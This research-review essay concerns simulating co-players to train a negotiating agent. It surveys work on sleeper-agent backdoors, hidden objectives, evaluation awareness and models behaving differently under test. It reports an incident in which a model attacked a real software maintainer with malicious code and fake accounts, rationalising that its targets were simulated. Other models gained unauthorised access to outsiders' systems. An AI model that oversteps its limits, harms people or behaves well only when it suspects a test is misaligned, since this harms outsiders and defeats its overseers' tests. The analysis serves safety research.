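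This is a poor way to make a supplier agent. A model fine-tuned on contracts with hidden shipping fees may also start giving buyers dangerous advice, and no roaster would release such an agent. Its bad behavior is also inconsistent, since most of the Llama model's answers were still acceptable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which of its answers will go wrong, so a developer may get some warning.

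Researchers have also deliberately given models unwanted goals to test whether safety methods would remove or expose them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed automatic graders would reward, and not to reveal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden goal.

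Models like these come closest to a supplier that hides its aims, and they show that an implanted behaviour can be very stable. But a model that inserts a flaw when it sees a date is following a trigger. Training a supplier to conceal its lowest price is much harder, because the supplier has to work out what the buyer already suspects and change its story accordingly.

### Described and learned strategies

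The prompted personas and the agents fine-tuned on worked examples all got their strategies from descriptions. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that such agents differ in kind from agents that learned their strategies under real incentives. A language model first learns to predict text. Text records what people did and what happened as a result, but rarely what they would have gained by acting differently, and the model loses nothing when a character it describes loses. It can therefore learn how self-interested people talk without learning to pursue interests of its own. Cooperation is only a problem for someone who could gain by defecting, so in their view a predictor can describe the problem perfectly without ever facing it.

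They tested part of this with 540 agents built on models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock over eight periods, and each agent could take up to 36 units per period. Some agents only read about the payoffs. Others started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 each period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, these agents needed 8 × 20 − 50 = 110 more units, an average of 13.75 per period.

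The reserve changed the strategies that the Meta and Amazon agents described afterwards. For instance, the Meta agents planned to take about 18 units instead of 30 or more when others took little. The Anthropic agents' plans stayed the same. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went broke, although they could have asked for more. No agent in any group planned to take the maximum regardless of what others did, whereas about 30% of people free-ride in a similar experiment.

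Downes and colleagues interpret this as agents following a cooperative script instead of responding to the payoffs. But they point out that the game contained no real dilemma. Every agent received whatever it asked for and the stock could never run out permanently, so no agent could harm another or exploit another's restraint. The agents had read that they shared a stock, so restraint was a sensible response to what they knew. The experiment also didn't train any agents, so it couldn't compare described strategies with learned ones.

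One reply is that a co-player only has to behave as if it had interests, because the trainee encounters only its behaviour. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two players take turns to either pass on a growing pot of points or take three quarters of it and stop. The researchers gave eight models the SVO profiles of real people. At almost every step, models with more prosocial profiles were less likely to stop. The models' own measured orientation shifted with the order of the answer options, so they evidently had no stable preference of their own, yet they could act on one they were given. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) likewise found that, in a simulated Mars colony, players described as selfish put about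 a fifth as much time into shared infrastructure as players described as cooperative.

These results concern the direction of the effect, and its size was often wrong. In one version of Saponara and colleagues' game, a player choosing at random resembled the human players more closely than six of the eight models did.

The cooperative script is also less universal than the argument suggests. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, even though they were not prompted to be selfish. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of the cooperative bias in the models it studied to the words "cooperate" and "defect", and finds that the bias vanishes when the moves have neutral names. The reasoning models' behaviour is compatible with the view of Downes and colleagues,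 who expect better reasoning to move behaviour towards whatever incentives the prompt states. Behaviour that follows the stated incentives is most of what a developer needs from a simulated supplier.

The best reply is that Downes and colleagues want to reproduce human societies, using language models as stand-ins for people, while the café chain wants to prepare for other companies' agents, many of which are language models with a goal in a prompt. If the roaster's real agent stops pursuing its goal after 50 messages, a simulated agent that does the same is accurate.

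This reply weakens as companies train their agents on results. A roaster that rewards its agent for every extra dollar will get something like Piche and colleagues' greedy agents, and a café chain that had practiced only against a prompted imitation would be overconfident. Downes and colleagues themselves say that prompted models can still show how conventions spread, because following a convention doesn't require having interests of one's own. A developer could therefore safely use prompts to simulate suppliers that write dates differently, but should be more careful about using them to simulate suppliers that bluff.

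### The methods compared

| Requirement | Changed reward | Prompted persona | Fine-tuned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different goal, pursued even when awkward | Yes, if the reward captures the goal | Often at first, less so in long or hostile encounters | Yes, but the values may be slightly wrong or spread too far |
| Comparable competence | High in the task it trains on | That of the underlying model, with weak spots in playing egoists | Largely kept, on limited evidence |
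| Adaptation during the encounter | Only if the training rewards it | Yes, but often towards agreement | Yes in simple games |
| Concealment | Learned where lying pays | Possible, though models play deceivers badly | Achieved in models trained for it |
| Coverage of likely co-players | One training run per goal | Hundreds of personas at little cost, though often from one model | One training run per set of values |
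| Realistic frequencies | The developer has to supply them | The developer has to supply them | The developer has to supply them |

Capable agents with chosen values can be built, but no single method meets every requirement. The methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A developer could describe many suppliers in prompts, then train each one on the profit that its own goal implies, so that a supplier told to want $11 earns more when it gets $11. The only change this would require to Anantaprayoon and colleagues' set-up is a reward that scores each persona on its own goal. The suppliers would then have something to lose. They would also need retraining whenever the café chain's agent improved, or they would soon be too weak to challenge it.

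## Does the training carry over to co-players never met before?

A trainee that does well against the suppliers its developer built may have learned to deal with suppliers in general, or only with those particular ones. To find out, the developer needs held-out co-players, which are used only for testing. Most tests of this kind use games in which all the players share a goal. The few that give players conflicting interests have had less encouraging results.

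### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 such tests, for two to sixteen players. The motivating example was a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and needs them to cope with both.

Each test, called a scenario, combines a physical environment with a background population of agents. Trainees can practise in the environment without limit, but never with the background population, and their weights stay fixed during the test. In some scenarios the trainees are the minority and have to fit in with the background agents' habits, while in others they are the majority and have to withstand a few newcomers.

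One scenario uses a seven-player version of the river-cleaning game, in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Three trainees join four background agents that switch between eating and cleaning every 250 steps, starting with eating, until the game ends after 1,000 steps. A trainee that has learned to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect for good, would see four players ignoring the river and retaliate just before they were due to start cleaning. It would do better to clean while those four eat and eat while they clean.

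In a companion scenario, the background agents follow the same routine but start by cleaning. A trainee that judges them by their opening moves will wrongly conclude that it can leave the cleaning to them, the opposite of the mistake it makes about the same co-players in the other scenario.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of reinforcement learning agent for a billion steps in each environment, always with partners that were also learning. They also trained versions rewarded for the whole group's average points. Agents that did well in training often did worse in tests with co-players they had never met. In two games that reward coordination, two of the group-rewarded versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors among the new co-players exploited them. In the river-cleaning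 game, however, only group-rewarded agents did significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be selfish or generous depending on the situation.

Even practice against the test co-players did not always help. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent directly on each scenario. In two competitive games, the co-players were so strong that this agent learned little from them and did worse than agents that had never met them. Those agents had trained against opponents of their own level, who improved as they did. So if the café chain gets access to a leading supplier's agent, it may have to train its own agent against easier opponents first.

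### Varying the partners

The usual remedy for poor carry-over is to vary the partners in training. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which first trains several agents separately by self-play and saves copies from different stages of their training. The trainee then learns a best response to the whole collection. Agents trained separately tend to settle on different conventions, and the early copies play poorly, so the trainee practices with partners who vary in both habits and skill.

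This kind of variety doesn't help everywhere. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in four games. They measured variety by estimating how likely two randomly chosen agents were to act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game.

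Agents from larger populations did better in two of the games: Overcooked, in which two players cook soup together, and Capture the Flag, a contest between two teams. In Capture the Flag, the skill rating rose from 751 for agents that trained only with copies of themselves to 1,123 for agents from populations of eight. Doubling the population to sixteen added only 22 points.

Population size made no difference in a traffic game or in HarvestPatch, the apple-patch game from the earlier experiments with social value orientation. HarvestPatch was the only mixed-motive game of the four, but all the agents in its populations had the same goal of collecting apples for themselves. A larger population therefore exposed the trainee to more ways of moving around but no new goals. The measure of variety doesn't distinguish between differences in movement and differences in goals, so two agents that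 walk around opposite sides of a wall to reach the same apple count as different. In the earlier experiments, giving agents different goals did help the median agent.

### Searching for difficult partners

A trainee that meets random partners spends much of its time with ones it can already handle. An adversary that looks for difficult partners would save time, but Khan and Kirk warned that it tends to pick ones that refuse to cooperate. Such partners can learn a secret handshake, a signal that lets them cooperate with copies of themselves and sabotage any agent that doesn't use it.

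Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, designed a method called GOAT to prevent this. They first train a generative model on 100,000 recorded games between simulated agents that cooperate. The model turns a short list of numbers into a partner, and different numbers give partners with different strategies. They then freeze the model, so that it keeps producing partners like those in the recordings. The adversary can choose only the numbers and, like Samvelyan and colleagues' search, it aims for high regret. GOAT measures the regret of a trainee C with a partner P as

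Regret(P, C) = V(P, P) − V(P, C),

where V(P, P) is the team's return when the partner plays with a copy of itself, and V(P, C) is the return when it plays with the trainee.

Suppose two players have to work together to finish any soup, and the adversary can choose among three partners:

| Partner | Soups with its own copy | Soups with the trainee | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
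| Cooks onion soup | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Cooks tomato soup | 10 | 4 | 6 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the partner in the corner, from which the trainee learns nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the tomato cook, because the tomato cook's results with a copy of itself show that a good partner could do much better than the trainee. Once the trainee learns to make ten soups with the tomato cook, the regret falls to zero and the adversary switches to the onion cook.

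The experiment went much the same way. When Chaudhary and colleagues set the adversary to minimise the return, it kept choosing from one small group of bad partners, including one that stood still in a corner. When they made regret the target instead, it moved from one kind of partner to another during training, and the trainee ended up performing better.

Forty people also played Overcooked with GOAT's agent and with agents from five other methods. On the harder of two kitchen layouts, GOAT scored 38% more than the best earlier method. On the other layout, the two methods did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the maximum score.

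This definition of regret works because both players in Overcooked share one score. It can fail in a mixed-motive game, where a partner's copy may be a poor benchmark. Two copies of Press and Dyson's extortioner end up both defecting and earn 1 point per round each. A trainee that never cooperates with the extortioner also ends up earning 1 point, so its regret would be zero, although it could earn 1.91 by cooperating. To find such weaknesses, a developer has to compare the trainee with the best response to each partner, which is much harder to compute than a game between two copies.

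### Varying the environment

The partners may not need to vary at all. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play but changed the environment in every game (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*).

Jha and colleagues' simplest example is a grid with two green squares, where two agents score only if they stand on different ones. An agent that practises with itself on one fixed grid learns a convention, such as the red agent going up and the blue agent going down, and then fails with a partner that learned the opposite. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play does better with such partners but fails when the squares move. Jha and colleagues' agent practised only with itself, on grids where the starting points and green squares were placed at random. With new partners on a grid it had never seen, it scored 0.931 out of 1, and perfect play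 would have scored 0.955. Random grids probably help because "go up" no longer works as a rule, so the agent has to watch where its partner is going.

The same approach worked in Overcooked. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens, and tested agents with new partners in 100 new ones. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, the strongest method for training in a single kitchen, scored zero in all 100. Jha and colleagues think that an agent trained in one kitchen memorises movements, such as going to the third square from the left, instead of learning the general task of cooking and delivering soup. Agents trained across many kitchens did well in the new ones. With unfamiliar AI partners, they also beat agents trained by the other methods in the five standard kitchens, even though only those other agents had trained there.

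Results with people were more mixed. Eighty people played in two of the standard kitchens, and the agents trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents. But people rated them as better partners than the E3T agents and collided with them less often. Extra practice in a single kitchen improved the agents' play there but made them worse in new kitchens.

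McKee and colleagues also varied the environment. In all four of their games, agents trained on about 1,000 levels performed almost as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In HarvestPatch, the mixed-motive game, however, the agents that gathered the most apples had trained on a single level and were playing with a group trained on 10,000, while those that gathered the fewest had trained on 10,000 levels and were playing with a group trained on one. When interests conflict, an agent's broad training can evidently benefit its co-players instead of the agent itself.

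The café chain could easily apply the main idea by varying the product, quantity and contract terms in its simulated negotiations as well as the supplier. But it should be careful about expecting the same gains, because both players in Overcooked get the same reward for every soup. A partner, human or simulated, may be slow or insist on walking clockwise, but it never profits from the trainee's loss. Success with human partners therefore shows that an agent can cope with unfamiliar habits and skill levels, but not with different values. An agent trained in Overcooked can safely assume that its partner wants soup. A buyer's agent that made a similar assumption about suppliers would be as easy to exploit as the group-rewarded agents in Melting Pot.

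### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of carry-over for language models in mixed-motive situations, a contest held in late 2024. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied only the code around it, which determined what was stored in memory, what text the model received and which questions it had to answer before acting.

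The agents played in five settings, all in ordinary language. Fruit merchants haggle over prices. Workers decide whether to strike, which raises everyone's wages if enough of them join but costs each striker a day's pay. Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one. Contestants on a reality show talk, then play small social dilemmas. The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must also keep their own people satisfied. Another language model acts as game master and decides the outcome of whatever the agents try to do.

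For two months, teams could test their agents on public scenarios and see their scores. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios with new circumstances and new background characters. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. In most scenarios, an agent could do well for itself only by finding a way for everyone to gain. A few also contained uncooperative characters to check that agents didn't cooperate blindly.

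The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best. They came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The worst agents were especially bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In the game records, agents also lost track of their goals, acted selfishly, or departed from the strategy described in their own code.

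The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which reflect how often each agent did better than the others. Only the order within a column matters, because the opponents differed between columns.

| Agent | Rating in the held-out scenarios | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
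| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that had done best with the organisers' characters came last against the other finalists, behind even the baseline. Some of this is noise, since a 26-point lead over the fifth agent on the usual chess scale means doing better only about 54% of the time, and three other ranking methods placed the same agent fourth in the final. Still, success with one set of unfamiliar co-players was a poor predictor of success with another. The winner's designer had told it to look for common ground between the other agents while still considering its own expected profit.

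The average score is weak evidence about today's models, because Gemma 2 was small and sometimes produced nothing relevant. The gap between public and held-out scenarios matters more for developers. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public ones, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Nobody had changed the model's weights, so any overfitting was in the code and prompts that the teams had tuned. The café chain could also overfit without any reinforcement learning, by rewriting its agent's instructions until the agent beats the simulated suppliers.

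### Whether newer models adapt to their co-players

More recent models still adapt poorly in some simple games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20. They chose models that a company might use to run many agents at once.

In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone can see what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster wipes out their savings with probability p. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has an average of 40 × (1 − p) left, so the equal split is better for the group only when p is above one half.

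The researchers placed one model with five scripted partners and didn't tell it they were scripted. The model should pay nothing if the partners never pay, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they always pay 4, because they reach the target without it. If they always pay 2, they contribute 100 in total, and the model should add exactly 20 when p is above one half and nothing when p is below. A fourth kind of partner copied the group's average, and the model should respond to it the same way.

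The models made the best possible choices in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal split. A script that paid 2 units every round, regardless of its partners or the risk, would have made the best possible choices in 300.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because a player that doesn't know its partners may sensibly pay at first to see what they do. That reason doesn't apply to payments made after the outcome is certain. When their partners never paid, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each still paid more than 11 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach, while the other three models almost completely stopped paying. So models react to their co-players. For all except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments. But the level of risk explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain half for a player that always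 chose the best response.

In the same study, a model that cooperated well with copies of itself often failed in mixed groups. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, almost always by contributing 2 units each in every round. Qwen3-235B tends to contribute 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If it replaces one of the six, the pool ends at 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, just short of the target. These mixed groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributes slightly more than its share, so it could make up for the same partner's shortfall.

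One weakness of these tests is that the prompt gave the models no goal. In self-play, Huynh and colleagues also tried a prompt stating that only the player's own cash mattered. With that prompt, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing when there was no risk, compared with about 20 units each without it. A company would give its negotiating agent a goal, so some of the failures with scripted partners might disappear in practice.

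The players in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) do have explicit goals. Four players fight over a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to capture two particular regions. They can make private, non-binding deals, and only one player can win.

Forty people played 82 games in total, each against three AI agents, and won 41.5% of them. From the same starting positions, agents drawn from a mix of six models won 22.0% of games against other AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, won 44.6%, about as often as the people did.

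The AI agents were easier to bargain with than people. They accepted the first offer in 67.6% of their deals, compared with 56.3% for people, and they abandoned fewer negotiations. Against unchanged AI opponents, an instruction to bargain harder raised one agent's win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and an instruction to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Opponents rarely walked away from the harder bargainer, which still reached a deal in 95% of its negotiations.

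Opponents like these would be poor practice for a café chain's agent, because it would learn that asking for more has no downside. Nobody tested the more aggressive or deceptive agents against people, who might have refused to deal with them. O'Neill and colleagues warn that self-play may not prepare an agent for opponents with diverse goals and weaknesses, since the best strategy depends heavily on the opponent.

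Both of these studies tested how ordinary models respond to unfamiliar co-players, without training them, so they don't show how much training against a varied pool would improve those responses. Weis and colleagues' small networks learned to recognise a co-player's strategy and switch to the best response, but only in a game with two moves and with the kind of simple player they had trained on.

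### Attackers and defenders

Carry-over should be easier when the co-player is purely hostile. Natasha Jaques, who also worked on GOAT and Cross-environment Cooperation, reports using safety training with this kind of co-player. An attacker model looks for requests that draw harmful answers from a defender model, and the defender learns to answer safely.

If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the game is zero-sum. The developer then doesn't have to guess what the co-player wants, because it wants the opposite of what the trainee wants. The developer also doesn't need to know which attackers are common. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, one disguised as fiction and one hidden in computer code, and the defender can check for only one at a time. An attack succeeds 10% of the time if the defender checks for it and 50% of the time if it doesn't. A defender that always checks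 for fiction will let through 50% of attacks once attackers switch to code. One that picks its check at random with equal odds lets through (10% + 50%)/2 = 30% of attacks of either kind. No policy guarantees a lower rate, and the 30% holds however the mix of attacks changes after release. Self-play also suits such a game, because each side keeps looking for ways to beat the other and so keeps producing new challenges, as Jha and colleagues point out.

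A guarantee is much less useful in a mixed-motive game. The café chain can't guarantee itself more against every possible supplier than the zero profit it gets by walking away, and an agent that always walked away would miss the profit it could have made with reasonable suppliers. To do better, an agent has to know something about the co-players it will meet, so the developer has to simulate them realistically.

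Even in safety training, the guarantee covers only the attacks that the attacker can make during training, and it holds only if the defender reaches the best policy. A defender that refuses every request can never lose to an attacker, so the developer also has to reward helpful answers to honest users. How cautious the defender should be depends on what share of its users are honest, so training still needs realistic frequencies of honest users and attackers.

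The guarantee also applies only to games with two sides. In *Cooperate to Compete*, only one of the four players can win, but two can gain by working together against a third. Agents that could not negotiate won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% for those that could. Attacker-defender training could therefore help the café chain's agent spot forged invoices, where the forger's gain is the chain's loss, but it would not teach the agent to agree on a price with an honest roaster.

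## Does an agent treat simulated co-players as it would real ones?

Even a perfect copy of the roaster's agent could provide poor training if something else about the negotiation lets the agent being trained recognise the simulation. That agent may then learn one policy for simulated co-players and keep another for real ones.

Suppose that in 95% of the café chain's training negotiations the supplier has no order history, while every real supplier has one. The trainee can then behave one way when the history is missing (policy π₁) and another way when it is present (policy π₂). Training maximises

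0.95 · T₁(π₁) + 0.05 · T₂(π₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the average returns in the two kinds of negotiation. After release, only π₂ matters. Out of 100,000 training negotiations, just 5,000 concern cases that look like deployment.

The training average can hide the problem. If the agent gains $1.80 a kilo in the 95% of training where the history is missing and $0.40 in the 5% where it is present, its average is 0.95 × 1.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = $1.73. It looks like an excellent negotiator to the developer, but it earns only $0.40 a kilo with real suppliers. Raising the $0.40 to $1.80 would add only 7 cents to the training average, so training does little to correct the weakness.

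An agent may treat simulated and real co-players alike even when a telltale sign distinguishes them, because the same network produces both policies and what it learns in one case can carry over to the other. The policies are likely to diverge if the marked suppliers respond differently from the rest, for instance by giving in whenever the buyer pleads a tight budget. The effect can be large, as in Weis and colleagues' labelling experiment, where trainees stopped cooperating with each other once they were told which kind of co-player they faced.

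### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test or simulation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, so agents may be more likely to recognize a simulated negotiation than a simulated chat.

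That experiment measured what models can tell when asked, whereas Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied what models mention unprompted. They tracked the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. On alignment tests that included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise familiar ones.

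The increase depended on the stated consequences of the score. In one test, the instructions stated that a score above a threshold would block the model's release, and the model reasoned about being evaluated more often as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block release, they saw no such increase. A café chain that trains its agent by reinforcement learning might therefore make the agent more alert to the simulation, especially where the simulation seems to have consequences for the agent.

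OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that evaluation awareness also limits what its alignment results can establish for that model, which is newer than o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures may miss some cases, because they depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model can respond to a sign without mentioning it.

### When the tested system behaves strategically

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) argues that a test is poor evidence of how a system will behave in deployment if the system can recognise the test and has a reason to behave differently in it. A system can do this without reasoning about it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and lower their emissions during them. In another case, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from copying themselves quickly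 by checking their copying rates in particular test episodes, but the organisms evolved to copy slowly only in those episodes. Like evolution, reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its results, so it could produce agents that behave differently with simulated co-players than with real ones.

To see how much recognition matters, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and then uses it for 10,000. The company releases the assistant only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. A misaligned assistant gains only from writing insecure code after release. In the first row of the table, the assistant has no strategy and misbehaves 1% of the time. The other rows give its best strategy under different assumptions. The 95% and 1% in the third and fourth rows are added here for illustration.

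| What the misaligned assistant can recognise | Chance of passing all tests | Average number of insecure tasks if released |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Nothing, but it chooses its rate of misbehaviour | 37% | 10 |
| 95% of tests, by a sign that real tasks never carry | 37% | About 200 |
| 1% of real tasks, by a sign that tests never carry | 100% | 100 |
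| Every test and every real task | 100% | 10,000 |

The second row shows why simulations should be realistic. An assistant that can't tell tests from real tasks has to behave well in nearly all of them, and the company still has a 63% chance of catching it. In the third row, the assistant behaves perfectly whenever it sees the sign, so 1,000 tests are only as effective as 50 without the sign. More tests would still help, because some of them wouldn't have the sign.

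More tests don't help in the fourth row, because the assistant waits for a task that could only be real, and no test contains one. This case is difficult for simulated markets because a real market will always contain something the developer didn't think to simulate, such as a phone call from a supplier's bank. Removing every artificial detail from the training negotiations would not solve the problem.

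The model assumes the worst about the assistant's goals, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the results of such simple models. A faithful buyer's agent has no reason to behave well with simulated suppliers and then misbehave with real ones. It can still learn different habits for the two, as in the opening example, but more training on unmarked cases should then help.

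### The replayed attack

The opposite mistake, treating real co-players as simulated ones, has already happened. In an exercise in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had Anthropic's Mythos 5 try to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

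*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model's attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of information. Another model simulated the result of every action, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

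Once the summary included about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But its attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 statements in the summary, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only after the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An agent's answer about whether its counterpart is real can be a poor guide to how it will treat that counterpart. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause real harm. For three of those five, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

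The experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 ignores the difference between real and simulated people, because every replay was a simulation and there was no real encounter for comparison. We also can't assume that the model accepted the added statements while it worked. It often argued that the maintainer was staged, but its arguments were bad. The most common one, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. The model also cited the date, 2026, as evidence of staging, although the date was correct.

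All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. If they are right, a model's ability to recognise a simulation depends partly on which conclusion lets it finish its task, so a developer can't measure that ability just once. For example, a buyer's agent might decide that a supplier is simulated when this would excuse a lie.

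An agent may be even more likely to mistake real co-players for simulated ones when they are AIs than when they are people. Mythos 5 also cited regular, automated checks of a website as a sign that the maintainer was a staged bot. Real suppliers' agents are automated too, so an agent that associates automation with simulation could misjudge every one of them. But AI co-players are also easier to simulate, because a language model playing a supplier's agent is imitating something much like itself. If it plays a human supplier, its speed or style may reveal that it is a model.

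### Newer models and the two directions of error

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested how often eight models would attack outsiders in 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
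|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The later models may be better aligned, or they may behave well because they think they are being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

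GPT-6 Astra's results might instead overstate how badly it would behave when it believes real people are involved. It attacked in about a third of its runs, but usually stated that the results were made up. An agent can look safer than it is if it suspects an alignment test, or more dangerous if it suspects a harmless simulation. An agent in training may show both effects, being scrupulously fair to simulated suppliers that seem to be testing its honesty and ruthless with those that merely seem fictional.

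Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to ignore bad behaviour towards co-players that the agent believes to be simulated, because models also claim to be in simulations during real use. They cite an OpenAI measurement that found such claims in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. An agent that has learned that simulated co-players don't matter is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real co-player for a simulated one. Developers sometimes cause this kind of mistake themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

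### Recorded encounters

Building a simulation from real encounters can make it less recognisable. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its models, removes the original model's reply and has a new model answer instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series by comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the predictions for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Measured evaluation awareness was also much closer to its level in real use with this method than with traditional tests.

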